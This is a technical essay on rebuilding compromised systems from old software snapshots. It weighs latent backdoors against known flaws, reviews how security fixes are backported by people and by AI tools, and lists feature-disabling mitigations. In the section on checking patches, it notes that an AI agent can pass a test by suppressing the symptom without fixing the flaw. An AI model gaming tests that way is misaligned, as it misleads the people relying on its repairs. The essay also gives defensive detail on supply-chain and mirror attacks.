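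He and colleagues recommend that finished applications use a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, much as a snapshot does. A rebuilder who chooses old versions of the main programs but lets the package manager fetch the rest would bring in code from after the cutoff date. Archiving everything avoids this problem.

They also simulated the effect of having the maintainers of a few important packages pin their dependencies and review every update. Without this, a malicious update to one of the 1,000 most influential packages would affect 1.93% of npm downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages did this, that share would fall by 30%, or by 76% if npm also let them pin indirect dependencies for their users. They assumed that these reviewers recognise every malicious update and approve every harmless one without delay. The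 xz case suggests this is too optimistic, but the results show how much a shared review of a few packages might achieve.

### How many backdoors an older copy excludes

None of these studies measures what someone rebuilding a system gains by using software from several years ago. The blog post *dependency cooldown considered harmful* uses a simulation and a formula to weigh malicious releases against longer exposure to published flaws, and argues against cooldowns. But it assumes the benefit of a cooldown is avoiding releases that registries soon withdraw, so it has little bearing on backdoors that stay hidden for years.

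This model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose attackers plant λ backdoors a year in a set of software, and people discover each latent backdoor at a constant rate of δ a year, so the average dwell time is 1/δ years. Eventually, discoveries balance new plantings, and a current copy then contains λ/δ latent backdoors on average.

A copy with a cutoff date *a* years ago also contained λ/δ latent backdoors on that date. Since then people have discovered some of them, which the rebuilder can remove. Each has a chance of e^(−δ*a*) of still being undiscovered, so the old copy now contains an average of

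(λ/δ)e^(−δ*a*)

latent backdoors. The table uses λ = 1, or one new backdoor a year. The last two columns give the chance that a copy has no latent backdoor at all, assuming that attackers plant them independently.

| Discovery rate | Latent in current copy | Latent in 3-year-old copy | Chance current copy is clean | Chance 3-year-old copy is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 37% | 95% |
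| δ = 0.1 | 10 | 7.4 | 0.005% | 0.06% |

With an average dwell time of one year, going back three years excludes nearly all the backdoors. With an average of ten years, it excludes more of them (2.6 instead of 0.95), but the copy almost certainly still has several. If one surviving backdoor is enough to compromise the rebuilt system, going back three years then achieves almost nothing. Reducing the number of backdoors by 95% requires going back about 3/δ years, which is 30 years when δ = 0.1.

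The assumption of a long-run balance matters more when δ is small. If attackers began planting backdoors only 20 years ago, then at δ = 0.1 the current copy has about 8.6 latent backdoors and the three-year-old copy has about 6.1. Restoring the older copy helps slightly more than the long-run balance suggests, but the conclusion doesn't change.

Measured dwell times suggest that δ differs widely between attacks. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious package releases that stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, which gives a δ of about 2,000 a year. A one-day cooldown would have excluded 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day cooldown would have excluded 40. An older average dwell time of 209 days, from Ohm and colleagues, gives a δ of about 1.7 a year. Both estimates come only from discovered backdoors, so the true rates are probably lower.

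Because the rates differ so much, applying the formula separately to each type of attack is better than using one average. In the earlier example of quick thefts and patient implants, going back a week would exclude nearly all the quick thefts. Going back three years would cut the average number of patient implants from 0.4 to 0.09, if their average dwell time is two years (δ = 0.5). Almost all the benefit of choosing a copy that is years old therefore comes from excluding patient implants, for which the data are worst.

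### How many more flaws an attacker can exploit

Suppose the copy had *N* undisclosed accidental flaws on its cutoff date, and each becomes public at a rate of μ a year. After *a* years, *N*(1 − e^(−μ*a*)) are public and *N*e^(−μ*a*) are not. An attacker can look up all the public ones. Suppose the attacker can also find a share *q* of the undisclosed ones without help.

Compare this with a current copy that has the same total number of flaws, because new mistakes have replaced those that programmers fixed. It has no unpatched public flaws, so the attacker can use only *qN*. The old copy has

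(1 − *q*)*N*(1 − e^(−μ*a*))

more usable flaws than the current one. With *N* = 1,000, μ = 0.3 and *a* = 3, about 593 of the old copy's flaws have become public. The value of μ is slightly higher than the 0.24 that the average lifetime measured by Alexopoulos and colleagues would give.

| Attacker's ability | Usable in old copy | Usable in current copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 5% of undisclosed flaws (*q* = 0.05) | 614 | 50 | 564 |
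| Finds 90% of undisclosed flaws (*q* = 0.9) | 959 | 900 | 59 |

An ordinary attacker finds twelve times as many usable flaws in the old copy as in the current one, while a very capable attacker finds only 7% more. If each usable flaw has an independent 1% chance of leading to a break-in, the ordinary attacker has a 39% chance of breaking into the current copy and a 99.8% chance of breaking into the old one. The very capable attacker has a chance above 99.9% of breaking into either.

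The comparison depends on the two copies having the same total number of flaws, and would change if developers were fixing flaws faster than they introduced them.

### Choosing an age

To combine the two formulas, someone has to decide how many usable flaws are as harmful as one latent backdoor. Call this number *R*. Going back a short way from the current version reduces the total expected harm if

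λ*R* > (1 − *q*)*N*μ

With the same numbers as before and λ = 1, *R* has to be above 285 for the weaker attacker but only above 30 for the stronger one. If people discover backdoors faster than they disclose flaws (δ > μ), each additional year excludes fewer new backdoors relative to the flaws it exposes. The best age is then

*a* = ln[λ*R* / ((1 − *q*)*N*μ)] / (δ − μ)

or zero if this is negative. For δ = 1 the formula gives these ages:

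| Harm from one backdoor | Best age if *q* = 0.05 | Best age if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 usable flaws | Current copy | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 usable flaws | 1.8 years | 5.0 years |
| 10,000 usable flaws | 5.1 years | 8.3 years |

The best choice shifts towards older copies if the attacker finds most flaws independently, or if the backdoor gives complete control while the flaws mostly let someone crash a program.

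The result is different if people discover backdoors more slowly than they disclose flaws, as with δ = 0.1. Published flaws then accumulate quickly at first and level off, while the old copy's advantage on backdoors keeps growing for decades. The best choice is either the current copy or the oldest one available, and a copy of medium age can be the worst. For the hospital whose archive goes back five years, facing the weaker attacker, the five-year-old copy is better than the current one only if a backdoor counts for more than about 190 flaws.

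Nobody knows *R*, δ for patient attackers, or *q* well enough to calculate a cutoff date this way, so the formulas are more useful for testing an argument. Someone who recommends a copy from three years ago, without later fixes, has to believe that people find most backdoors within a few years and that a backdoor is hundreds of times worse than a typical flaw, or that the attacker can find most flaws anyway.

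### Deciding on a single fix

The rebuilder can also keep the old copy and decide about each later fix separately. A fix is worth applying when the expected harm from the flaw is greater than the expected harm from the fix:

(chance that someone exploits the flaw) × (harm from the break-in) > (chance that the fix is bad) × (harm from a bad fix)

This is Beattie and colleagues' rule, except that a fix can also be bad because it is malicious. Both probabilities cover the whole time the copy will be in use.

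Suppose a break-in through an ordinary flaw costs €1 million, a new backdoor costs €10 million, and each fix has a 0.1% chance of being malicious. The expected harm from a fix is €10,000, so it is worth applying if the chance that the flaw will be exploited is above 1%. A flaw in a public web server with a 5% chance of exploitation has an expected harm of €50,000, so the rebuilder should fix it. A flaw that requires an account on the machine might have a 0.05% chance of exploitation and an expected harm of €500, so the fix is not worth the risk. Reading a fix carefully lowers the risk of applying it but takes time.

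Applying the rule requires knowing what a fix repairs, and vendors don't always disclose this. Massacci and Di Tizio mention a WhatsApp update that fixed a vulnerability the spyware company NSO Group had been exploiting. The release note listed only that users could now see stickers in full size.

### How small risks add up

A risk of 0.1% seems negligible for one fix, but the three-year-old copy in the model has 593 published flaws and might need around 600 fixes. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one fix is malicious is

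1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%

Applying only 12% of the fixes, the proportion of updates in the espionage study, would reduce the chance of applying at least one malicious fix to 7%. Applying all 600 after a review that catches nine in ten malicious fixes would reduce it to 6%.

Whether 45% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Most of the danger may also come from a few flaws. For example, 20 of the 600 flaws might each have a 10% chance of exploitation, and the other 580 a 0.01% chance each. This model counts an ordinary break-in as one unit of harm, however many flaws the attacker uses, and a malicious fix as ten units.

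| Choice | Expected harm from flaws | Expected harm from fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply no fixes | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Apply the 20 most urgent | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Apply all 600 | 0 | 4.51 | 4.51 |

Selective patching does best here, and the rule for a single fix gives the same 20 fixes. But the rule can fail if the danger is spread evenly across the flaws. If each of the 600 flaws had a 2% chance of exploitation, each fix would satisfy the rule on its own, but applying them all would raise the expected harm from about 1 to 4.5. A break-in is nearly certain until almost every flaw is closed, so the first few hundred fixes add risk while preventing very little. Blocking access to the machine is then better than starting to patch.

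The risks of different fixes are rarely independent. If 600 fixes come from 20 projects, and each project has a 0.1% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance of at least one malicious fix is about 2%. But an attacker who controls a project could tamper with all 30 of its fixes. Counting fixes therefore overestimates the chance of a compromise and underestimates the damage it would do. A better measure is probably the number of separate people and build machines the rebuilder has to trust.

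### What the model leaves out

The formula for flaws gives the same weight to a bug that crashes a text editor as to one that lets an attacker take control of a server. It also ignores reachability, which is whether an attacker can get data to the faulty code. A copy with 600 known flaws, all in features that are switched off, is safer than one with a single flaw in its login program. Reachability matters for backdoors too, since many can be used only over a network connection.

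Constant rates are another simplification. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities as a queue that each flaw joins when somebody discovers it and leaves when somebody patches it. The model closely reproduced the number of open flaws in a set of open-source projects, but the discoveries came in bursts and the rates changed over time. Microsoft's batches of September and October 2026 were one such burst, and a μ estimated from earlier years would not have reflected them.

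The planting rate is even less likely to be constant after a known compromise. If the hospital learns that its intruders arrived eight months ago, any backdoors they planted are no older than that. A copy from nine months ago contains none of them, whatever the value of δ, and going back another four years helps only against other attackers. Good evidence of when the intruders arrived, in the organisation and at its suppliers, would help more in choosing the cutoff date than a better estimate of any rate in the model.

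## Adding later fixes selectively: practice and experiments

Programmers can add most small security fixes to an old copy with little or no change to the fix. Fixes that depend on newer code take longer to adapt and cause errors more often. Honest mistakes in fixes are far more common than known attempts to add malicious ones, so a rebuilder who looks only for backdoors will miss most of the bad fixes.

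### From a published fix to a patched old copy

The programmer first has to find the fix. A security notice may name only the release that contains it, and that release may also include hundreds of unrelated changes. If the project has a public repository, its history usually shows which change repaired the flaw. But Optimized by Otto reports that in late 2025 only 93% of Debian's source packages were on its shared repository server, and that the maintainers of Bash and some other key packages kept no version history of their Debian packaging. For packages like these, the programmer may have to compare two complete releases and work out which differences matter.

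The next step is to separate the repair from the other edits in the same change. Some vendors mix repairs with new features on purpose, as Jaeger pointed out in the SolarWinds debate. The repair then has to fit the old code, where the same function may have a different name, be in a different file or not exist.

The programmer compiles the result with the snapshot's compiler and libraries, because a current compiler would bring in software from after the cutoff date. The old compiler may reject a fix that uses newer language features, and the programmer then has to rewrite those lines.

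Finally, the programmer checks that the program still does its job and that the attack no longer works. The second check needs an input that triggers the flaw, and passing it doesn't prove the flaw is fixed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that an AI agent can pass an automated test by suppressing the symptom without fixing the flaw. For example, it could make the program ignore the error the test looks for.

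*PortGPT* (2025), which introduces an automated backporting tool of the same name, describes how a human expert handled a real case. CVE-2022-32250 is a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program use memory the kernel has already released. The developers fixed it by moving a check earlier. The fix had two parts, and neither fitted Linux 5.4, so someone asked for volunteers on the mailing list.

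For the first part of the fix, the expert found the right function and then read the project's history to see why the surrounding code differed. Developers had renamed a variable, so the expert used the old name in the fix. The second part changed a function that Linux 5.4 did not have. The history showed that developers had later created this function by moving code out of another function in a different file, so the expert applied the fix to that original function, again with a different variable name. The expert then compiled and tested the result and tried to run the known exploit.

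Nearly every step relied on the project's history, including the years after the old version. A rebuilder therefore needs to be able to read the newer repository, even if none of its code will run on the rebuilt machines.

### Fixes that stay small and fixes that grow

In *BackportBench*, Zhong, Huang and He (2025) show a fix for Django, a framework for building websites. The fix replaces two lines with three in a function that decides whether a web address is safe. The newer code refers to the parts of an address by name and the older code by position, so the backport changes only a few references. Someone who knows the programming language could check the change in minutes.

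Even a fix this short can be wrong in the old code. In an example constructed for *PortGPT*, the fix stops a program from copying more than 63 characters into a space in memory. In the old version, that space has another name and holds only 32 bytes. A tool that changes the name but keeps the limit produces a patch that looks right but still lets the program write past the end of the space. So the reviewer has to read the surrounding old code as well as the fix.

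Other fixes need code that the old version lacks. Zhong and colleagues describe a Java fix that adds one call to a function that sets up a filter. The older version had no such function, so the developers had to write one and call it from two places.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, give a harder example from the Linux kernel. The new code stores a setting in a data structure that an older kernel, used by the phone system GrapheneOS, didn't have, so the backport had to pass the setting through a chain of four functions. A programmer could instead add the missing structure first, but it may depend on other earlier changes. After a few rounds of this, the old copy contains a good part of the new version, and the rebuilder has to trust everyone who wrote that part.

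Zhong and colleagues classified 619 backports of security fixes in Python, Java and JavaScript packages. Of these, 48.0% needed no change and 25.8% only had to go in a different place in the code. Another 21.8% needed changes to the logic or structure, and most of the rest needed different names. Backports that needed no change came an average of 3.5 days after the original fix, while those that needed structural changes came after 10.2 days.

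These proportions are probably too optimistic for a copy that is several years old. The collection omits fixes that developers chose not to backport or couldn't adapt, and most of the backports it includes went back no more than one major version.

### A good case: one xz patch for every affected version

The repair of CVE-2025-31115, a flaw in xz's multithreaded decoder, shows how a project can help people with old copies. XZ Utils added the fix to its older branches without making new releases from them, and published a single patch that applies to every affected release, from 5.3.3alpha to 5.8.0. With this patch, someone on version 5.4.1 can fix the flaw without moving to 5.4.2 or later, and so avoid most of Jia Tan's work.

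The patch makes four changes to one source file, adding 56 lines and removing 58 in total. The first corrects a comment, and the second simplifies how the decoder stops its threads. The third fixes the actual bug. A thread that ran into invalid data used to release memory that the main thread might still be writing to. Now the memory stays in place until the decoder shuts its threads down. The fourth stops a thread from modifying a variable without proper locking, which Collin thought was harmless by then but still worth fixing.

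A rebuilder who wanted only the third change would have to rework it, because it modifies lines that the second change moves. Taking all four is easier, and Collin explains the reason for each. He also names a reviewer, Sebastian Andrzej Siewior, who wrote the original version of the decoder. Collin says his own later changes introduced the flaw. Few projects provide this much information about a fix or prepare one patch for three years of releases.

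### How often fixes go wrong

The largest study of the question is probably *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* by Li and Paxson (2017), which covered more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability, and that nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. At those rates, the 600 fixes in the earlier model would include about 42 that are incomplete and about 30 that break something. With the model's assumed 0.1% chance of malice, they would include less than one malicious fix on average.

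People may be finding more of these failures now. Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security examined fixes on GitHub to see what share were reported as broken within 90 days. That share rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% within months, jumping after March 2026, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’*. Yomtov found a similar jump in the CVE records.

This measure counts reports, so it can't show whether fixes have become worse. Programmers in a hurry may be writing worse fixes, or researchers with AI tools may be finding mistakes that would have gone unnoticed before. The jump came just as AI models for security work were appearing, although Terra did not blame AI directly. The figure also isn't comparable with Li and Paxson's 7%, because it excludes failures discovered after more than 90 days.

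Yomtov also found that fixes for flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities were four times as likely to be reported broken as other fixes from the same vendors. He thinks this is because exploited flaws attract more researchers. A rebuilder needs the fixes for exploited flaws most, so each is worth checking for a second fix. Many of the broken fixes rejected only a list of known bad inputs, so an attacker could get past them by finding one that wasn't on the list.

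Distributions can also introduce their own mistakes. In 2006 a Debian maintainer disabled two lines in Debian's copy of OpenSSL because they triggered warnings from Valgrind, the tool that later reported errors caused by the xz backdoor. One of the lines fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without it, the generator's output depended on little more than a process number, which had at most 32,768 possible values, so an attacker could work out all the possible keys in advance. Debian announced the flaw in May 2008, about 20 months after the change.

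The OpenSSL change was tiny, public and well meant, and the maintainer had asked about it on an OpenSSL mailing list beforehand. It shows the danger of editing security code without fully understanding it, which is a risk in any backport. Users had to install the corrected package and also replace every key they had made with the faulty one.

### Flawed patches sent on purpose

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux developers would notice deliberately flawed patches. Working under invented names, they sent small patches that each fixed a minor problem but would also have created a vulnerability. They planned to warn the developers before anyone added the patches to the kernel. In their paper, they call such patches "hypocrite commits" and argue that attackers could use them to plant vulnerabilities in open-source software.

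The experiment used only three flawed patches. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch from the invented identities. But even if reviewers stopped all three, the true share of such patches that get past review could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence both for the researchers' warning and for the board's view that the review process had worked.

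In April 2021, after another member of the research group sent a series of poor patches, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university and proposed removing its earlier ones. Volunteers then reviewed 435 past changes, far more than the experiment had involved. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed repair. Most of the others no longer mattered or already had a later fix. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

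As far as anyone could tell, the 39 faulty changes were unrelated to the experiment. A rebuilder who starts to distrust a contributor will probably also read hundreds of changes and find ordinary-looking bugs, with no sure way to tell whether any were deliberate.

### Backporting by machine

Adapting an existing fix is much easier for software than writing a new one, because the original patch already contains the correct change and a backporting tool only has to transfer it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people find and repair kernel flaws, reports that AI models repaired at most 6% of 80 difficult kernel crashes, and no more than two of the 80 even when given the exact file and function.

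PortGPT gives an AI model tools to search the code, read the project's history and compile its attempts, so it can work much like the human expert described above. It handled 89% of 1,815 cases from earlier studies but only 62% of 146 more complex ones. It also adapted nine of 18 recent fixes for Linux 6.1, and the Linux developers accepted all nine.

Yang and colleagues later tested five backporting tools under the same rules. Each tool did worse than its creators had reported. Mystique's score fell from 92.4% to 14.7%, partly because the new test used stricter criteria and different cases, while PortGPT's fell only from 89.2% to 80.5%. They then tried four of the tools on 634 newer fixes for C and C++ programs, and PortGPT again did best.

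The table compares PortGPT's results on these newer fixes with the proportions that Zhong and colleagues found in real backports. The two studies used different programming languages and slightly different categories.

| What has to change | Share of real backports | PortGPT's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.0% | 85.2% |
| Only the location | 25.8% | 74.4% |
| Names | 4.4% | 49.4% |
| Logic or structure | 21.8% | 24.0% |

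PortGPT also did worse on larger changes. It succeeded with 74.1% of fixes that affected one file, but with 26.3% of those that affected more than five. No tool succeeded with a fix of more than 500 changed lines.

These rates depend on how closely the result matched the developers' own backport, so a correct but unusual solution may count as a failure. For 45 of the fixes, Yang and colleagues could also run a working attack and the project's tests. PortGPT's patch blocked the attack and passed the tests for 36 of them. Feeding the error messages back to the tool for further attempts raised the number only to 37.

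Some failures are easy to catch, such as a patch that is empty or doesn't compile. In the sample of failures the researchers examined by hand, 6.7% were patches that used the newer version's name for something that had a different name or behaved differently in the older version. These patches compile but do the wrong thing. Another 39.2% changed only some of the places that needed changing.

PortGPT took 2.2 minutes and $0.38 per fix, so it could attempt all 600 fixes in the model in under a day for about $230. But its overall success rate was 66%, so about 200 of the results would be wrong, and the rebuilder would have to find out which ones.

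Success also varies with the programming language. In Zhong and colleagues' own test, the best combination of AI model and tools solved 70.8% of 202 tasks, including 91.1% of those in Python but only 46.3% in Java and 43.5% in JavaScript. PortGPT ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Zhong and colleagues used models from 2025. Current models would probably do better on the same tasks, but a rebuilder still needs a way to recognise the failures.

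### Ubuntu's AI-written patches

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has begun using automated backporting on a large scale. Its security teams published about 1,400 fixes a quarter in early 2025 and about 3,100 by mid-2026, according to It's FOSS's *Canonical is Now Shipping AI-Written Security Patches to Ubuntu Pro Users*. Canonical said there were almost as many CVEs in October 2026 as in all of 2025, and it expects roughly ten times more in 2027.

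In November 2026 it introduced Surge, a system in which AI models adapt fixes for known flaws to the older software versions in Ubuntu. One model checks whether a flaw affects Ubuntu, and another collects the original fix and the code around it. Several competing models then each write a backport. A separate panel of models picks the best one, and a human engineer takes over if the panel disagrees or has low confidence. The chosen patch then goes through the same automated tests as any other Ubuntu package.

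Ubuntu Pro customers can install these patches before Canonical's staff finish reviewing and testing them, according to Help Net Security's *Ubuntu AI security patches are here* (2026). The patches come through a separate channel, the Edge archive, which customers have to switch on. Regular security updates still go through human checks first.

Canonical leaves the kernel out of Surge because kernel fixes need a different method, but it offers a similar choice for kernel releases. These now spend one week in building and basic checks and a second in full testing, and administrators in a hurry can take them after the first week, according to Help Net Security's *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (2026).

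Canonical says that Surge's design protects against both faulty updates and supply-chain attacks. The first claim is plausible, since several models are less likely to all make a given mistake than one model is, but the second is harder to accept. If an attacker has put malicious code into the original fix, every competing model starts from that code, and a faithful backport will keep it. The panel would have to detect that the original was bad, which is a different task from choosing the best adaptation of it. Detection would be harder still if a hostile AI had influenced the models on the panel.

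The Edge archive is more useful to a rebuilder as a source of draft backports than as a source of updates. A programmer can compare Surge's backport with the original fix and the old code, which should take less time than adapting the fix from scratch.

### What each safeguard catches

Reading the source of a fix is the most direct safeguard, and it works best if the change is small and comes with an explanation. Even then, reviewers need to understand the surrounding code, because small changes can do a lot of damage. Debian's OpenSSL mistake involved two lines, and a single full stop sabotaged Landlock in xz.

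A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed if the two are independent. In the xz case, several of the accounts that pressed Collin to hand over control probably belonged to the attacker, and different names on a public mailing list don't prove that they are different people. The reviewers should be people the rebuilder knows, and each should reach a verdict before seeing the other's.

Even then, reviewers will often disagree. In Yang and colleagues' study, two independent checks of 315 adapted functions agreed in only 76.5% of cases on whether the adaptation was correct. These were difficult cases, which had already passed automated comparisons without matching the developers' version exactly. More reviewers also can't help with a flaw that none of them can see. If 5% of malicious fixes are too well disguised for any reader to detect, at least 5% will get through, however many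 people read them.

The rebuilder can avoid using any code written after the cutoff date by asking a programmer to write a new fix from a description of the flaw. This keeps out anything an attacker hid in the official patch, but the programmer loses the existing fix that makes backporting easy. The approach works well for simple flaws such as a missing length check. AI models' poor results on kernel crashes suggest that complicated flaws are hard to fix this way, although skilled programmers would presumably do better. The description may also be vague or deliberately misleading.

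A middle course is to have one person read the official fix and explain what it needs to achieve, while a second person writes the code without seeing the original. For the xz decoder, the explanation could be a single sentence saying that the memory must not be freed while the main thread might still write to it. An attacker would then have to hide the malicious effect in an explanation that both people accept.

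Reproducible builds protect a later step, the build itself. A build is reproducible if people who compile the same source code on separate machines get files that are identical to the last bit. If one machine secretly adds something, its file differs from the others. The Orion backdoor was added during the build, so an independent build from the clean source could have exposed it. Reproducible builds would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because everyone who compiled the same tarball under the same conditions would have got the same malicious library. They also fail if all the builders use the same compromised compiler, so builders should get their copies of the archived compiler from different places.

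It can also help to accept only fixes from before the suspected compromise, but the dates of the compromise and of each fix can be hard to establish. SolarWinds moved its estimate of when the intruders arrived about eight months earlier during its investigation. The date on a change in a repository doesn't prove when it was made, because the person who makes the change can set the date to anything. Even dates that nobody falsified may not show when the code was written. Collin's four xz changes, for example, all carry the same time to the second. A copy of the fix in an independent archive from before the compromise is much better evidence.

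The date rule also excludes many of the fixes a rebuilder would want in late 2026, when so many flaws became public within a few months. The rule is most useful when the only complete snapshot is much older than the compromise, because the rebuilder can then add all the fixes from the years in between with less reason to suspect them.

### Valid signatures, missing fixes and old versions

A valid signature shows where a fix came from, but not whether it is harmless. Jia Tan could sign xz releases like any other maintainer, and SolarWinds signed the backdoored versions of Orion because its build system had produced them in the normal way.

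A signature establishes a release's origin only if the rebuilder knows whose key made it. When Optimized by Otto checked the release of xz 5.8.1, the verification software reported a good signature in Collin's name but warned that nothing certified the key as his. An attacker can create a new key under any name, so the rebuilder should compare the key's fingerprint with a record from before the compromise, such as the copy of the xz project's signing key that Debian includes in its source package.

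An attacker can also do harm without forging anything. *A Look in the Mirror* (Cappos et al., 2008) studied attackers who control a mirror, a server that distributes copies of a distribution's packages. Such an attacker can keep offering an old package list with its genuine signature, so that users never learn about newer fixes, or offer an old, validly signed version of a package that has a known vulnerability. To show how easy it was to gain control of a mirror, the researchers invented a company, rented a server and got it accepted as an official mirror by five popular Linux distributions.

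Package managers commonly defend against replayed old files by refusing to replace a package with a lower version and by rejecting package lists that have passed an expiry date. Both defences work poorly during a rebuild. A newly installed machine has no record of which version it should have. The lists in an old snapshot expired long ago, so people who install from Debian's public archive of past versions often have to switch off the expiry check. With the check off, the machine can't distinguish a legitimate archive from an attacker replaying old files.

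The rebuilder can keep the snapshot separate from the source of later fixes. They can turn off the expiry check for the snapshot and compare its lists with checksums recorded earlier and stored elsewhere, but they should leave the check on for later fixes. They should also get the list of published flaws through several unrelated routes, such as a different internet connection and a trusted organisation abroad, and look for fixes that appear in one list but not in another.

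Withheld fixes would be especially hard to notice after an incident in which the authorities cut networks, because several weeks without updates would seem normal. An attacker could also pass on the first version of a fix but withhold a later correction to it. The rebuilder would then record the flaw as repaired, while the attacker would know how to get around the repair.

### Three fixes for one old copy

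Suppose the hospital has a snapshot from late January 2023 and is deciding in late 2026 which fixes to add. As in the earlier example, an ordinary break-in costs €1 million, a backdoor costs €10 million and a fix has a 0.1% chance of being malicious. Careful review stops nine in ten malicious fixes, so the expected harm from backdoors is €1,000 per fix.

Honest mistakes add to the expected harm. If a faulty fix costs €20,000 in lost working time and 5% of the fixes that apply unchanged are faulty, mistakes add €1,000 per fix, for a total of €2,000. If 30% of the fixes that the hospital's programmers have to restructure are faulty, mistakes add €6,000 per fix, for a total of €7,000. All these figures, and the chances of exploitation below, are invented for the example.

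| Flaw | Expected harm from leaving it | Expected harm from the fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31115 (xz decoder) | €30,000 | €2,000 | Apply the fix |
| CVE-2026-34743 (xz index) | €100 | €2,000 | Leave it out |
| CVE-2026-98432 (Linux), multipath TCP on | €100,000 | €7,000 | Adapt the fix |
| CVE-2026-98432 (Linux), multipath TCP off | €2,000 | €7,000 | Leave it out for now |

The snapshot contains xz 5.4.1, which has the decoder flaw. The hospital uses this decoder to unpack compressed scans from outside clinics, so the staff estimate a 3% chance of exploitation. Two programmers separately read Collin's standalone patch. The staff then compile the patched xz on two machines with the archived compiler, check that ordinary files still unpack correctly, and test it on a damaged file that crashed the old version.

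The second xz flaw matters only if a program combines rarely used functions in an unusual order, and none of the hospital's programs do. The flaw has a 0.01% chance of being exploited, so even a well-reviewed fix would carry more risk than the flaw itself. The staff record why they left the fix out, so that anyone who later installs a program that uses those functions knows to reconsider the decision.

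The Linux flaw is the most dangerous of the three because an attacker needs no account on the machine. The staff estimate a 10% chance that someone will exploit it on a public server. Suppose the official fix relies on functions that the old kernel doesn't have, so the programmers would have to restructure it. The known attack needs multipath TCP, which the hospital doesn't use. Switching that feature off takes a minute and reduces the estimated chance to 0.2%. The hospital can then wait for the kernel's maintainers to publish a backport for its version, which would probably be better than one the hospital's programmers wrote under pressure. If the server did need multipath TCP, it would be better to adapt the fix immediately, even with a 30% chance of getting it wrong the first time.

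## Running an old copy safely without patches

The hospital postponed a difficult backport by switching off multipath TCP. A rebuilder can protect against many other known vulnerabilities in a similar way, without adding code from after the cutoff date. The options, roughly from strongest to weakest, are to leave out the faulty component, switch off the feature that contains the flaw, keep the machine off networks, filter the data it receives, or confine the program so that a successful attack does less damage.

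Reaching a flaw often takes more than getting data to the faulty code. Java4Shell, the flaw in OpenJDK's fast Base64 decoder, requires several conditions at once. The server must have a recent processor of the right type. Java must have switched from its ordinary decoder to the fast one, which took about 10,000 decodes in a test by the security firm Upwind, according to Hackaday. An application must also pass the attacker's data to that decoder. GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) concluded that these conditions did not occur together in the company's production systems, although one component included an affected version of Java.

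A machine that accepts no incoming connections may still be exposed. According to Hacktron's *Java4Shell*, a malicious server can attack a Java program that connects to it.

### Leaving the component out

Attackers can't exploit code that isn't on the machine, whether or not anyone has published the flaw. In May 2026, AlmaLinux (2026), which publishes a Linux distribution, warned of Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that gave ordinary users full control. Administrators who could not restart with a new kernel could block the affected modules, parts of the kernel that load only when needed. The block disabled a common form of encrypted network link and the AFS network file system, so it was unsuitable for anyone who used either.

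Six days later AlmaLinux announced a fix for Fragnesia, the third flaw of this type in the same area of code in under two weeks. Fragnesia was a separate mistake, but the attack used the same modules, according to BlueOnyx's *AlmaLinux*. The patch for Dirty Frag fixed only that flaw, but an administrator who had kept the earlier block on these modules was probably protected before anyone published Fragnesia.

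Removing a component also removes any latent backdoor in it, but it is hard to find every copy of the component and every program that depends on it. Many products and container images include their own copy of Java, and Hackaday points out that tools that scan a project's libraries won't find Java4Shell, because the flaw is in the Java runtime. Someone rebuilding a system will probably miss fewer copies by starting with a minimal installation and adding what is needed than by deleting things from a full one.

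### Switching the feature off

Each of three flaws from earlier sections has a setting that avoids the known attack or the faulty code.

| Flaw | Setting | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Java4Shell | Start Java with `-XX:-UseBASE64Intrinsics` | Any Java process started without the option |
| CVE-2026-98432 (Linux) | Set `net.mptcp.enabled=0` and restart the services | The same flaw through ordinary connections |
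| CVE-2025-31115 (xz) | Use `xz --decompress --threads=1` or `xzdec` | Other programs that use the multithreaded decoder |

The Java setting works best, because it makes Java use its regular decoder, which does not have the flaw and is only slightly slower, according to GitLab. Hacktron lists several affected releases, including Java 18 to 20, that no longer receive updates and so will not get an official fix. Someone whose snapshot contains one of them can use the setting or move to another release. The setting takes effect only when a Java process starts, so staff need to check every running process, including those on standby servers. A replacement server that starts with default settings will have the flaw again.

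The multipath TCP setting is much weaker. It doesn't affect sockets (the connection points through which programs send and receive network data) that are already open, so the administrator also has to restart the programs that use them. More importantly, the faulty code handles ordinary TCP connections too. Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* explains that people recommend the setting only because the one known exploit, which Anthropic developed and has not released, uses multipath TCP. IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke* reports that Red Hat, another Linux company, likewise warns that machines with the feature switched off remain vulnerable.

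An attacker therefore has a reason to look for a version of the exploit that works over ordinary TCP. The attack depends on precise timing, but a failed attempt only breaks one connection, so the attacker can try again. Anthropic's exploit took 48 minutes to find a first address in the kernel's memory and another five minutes to gain full control. Even without a complete exploit, an attacker may be able to crash the server through any open TCP port, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*.

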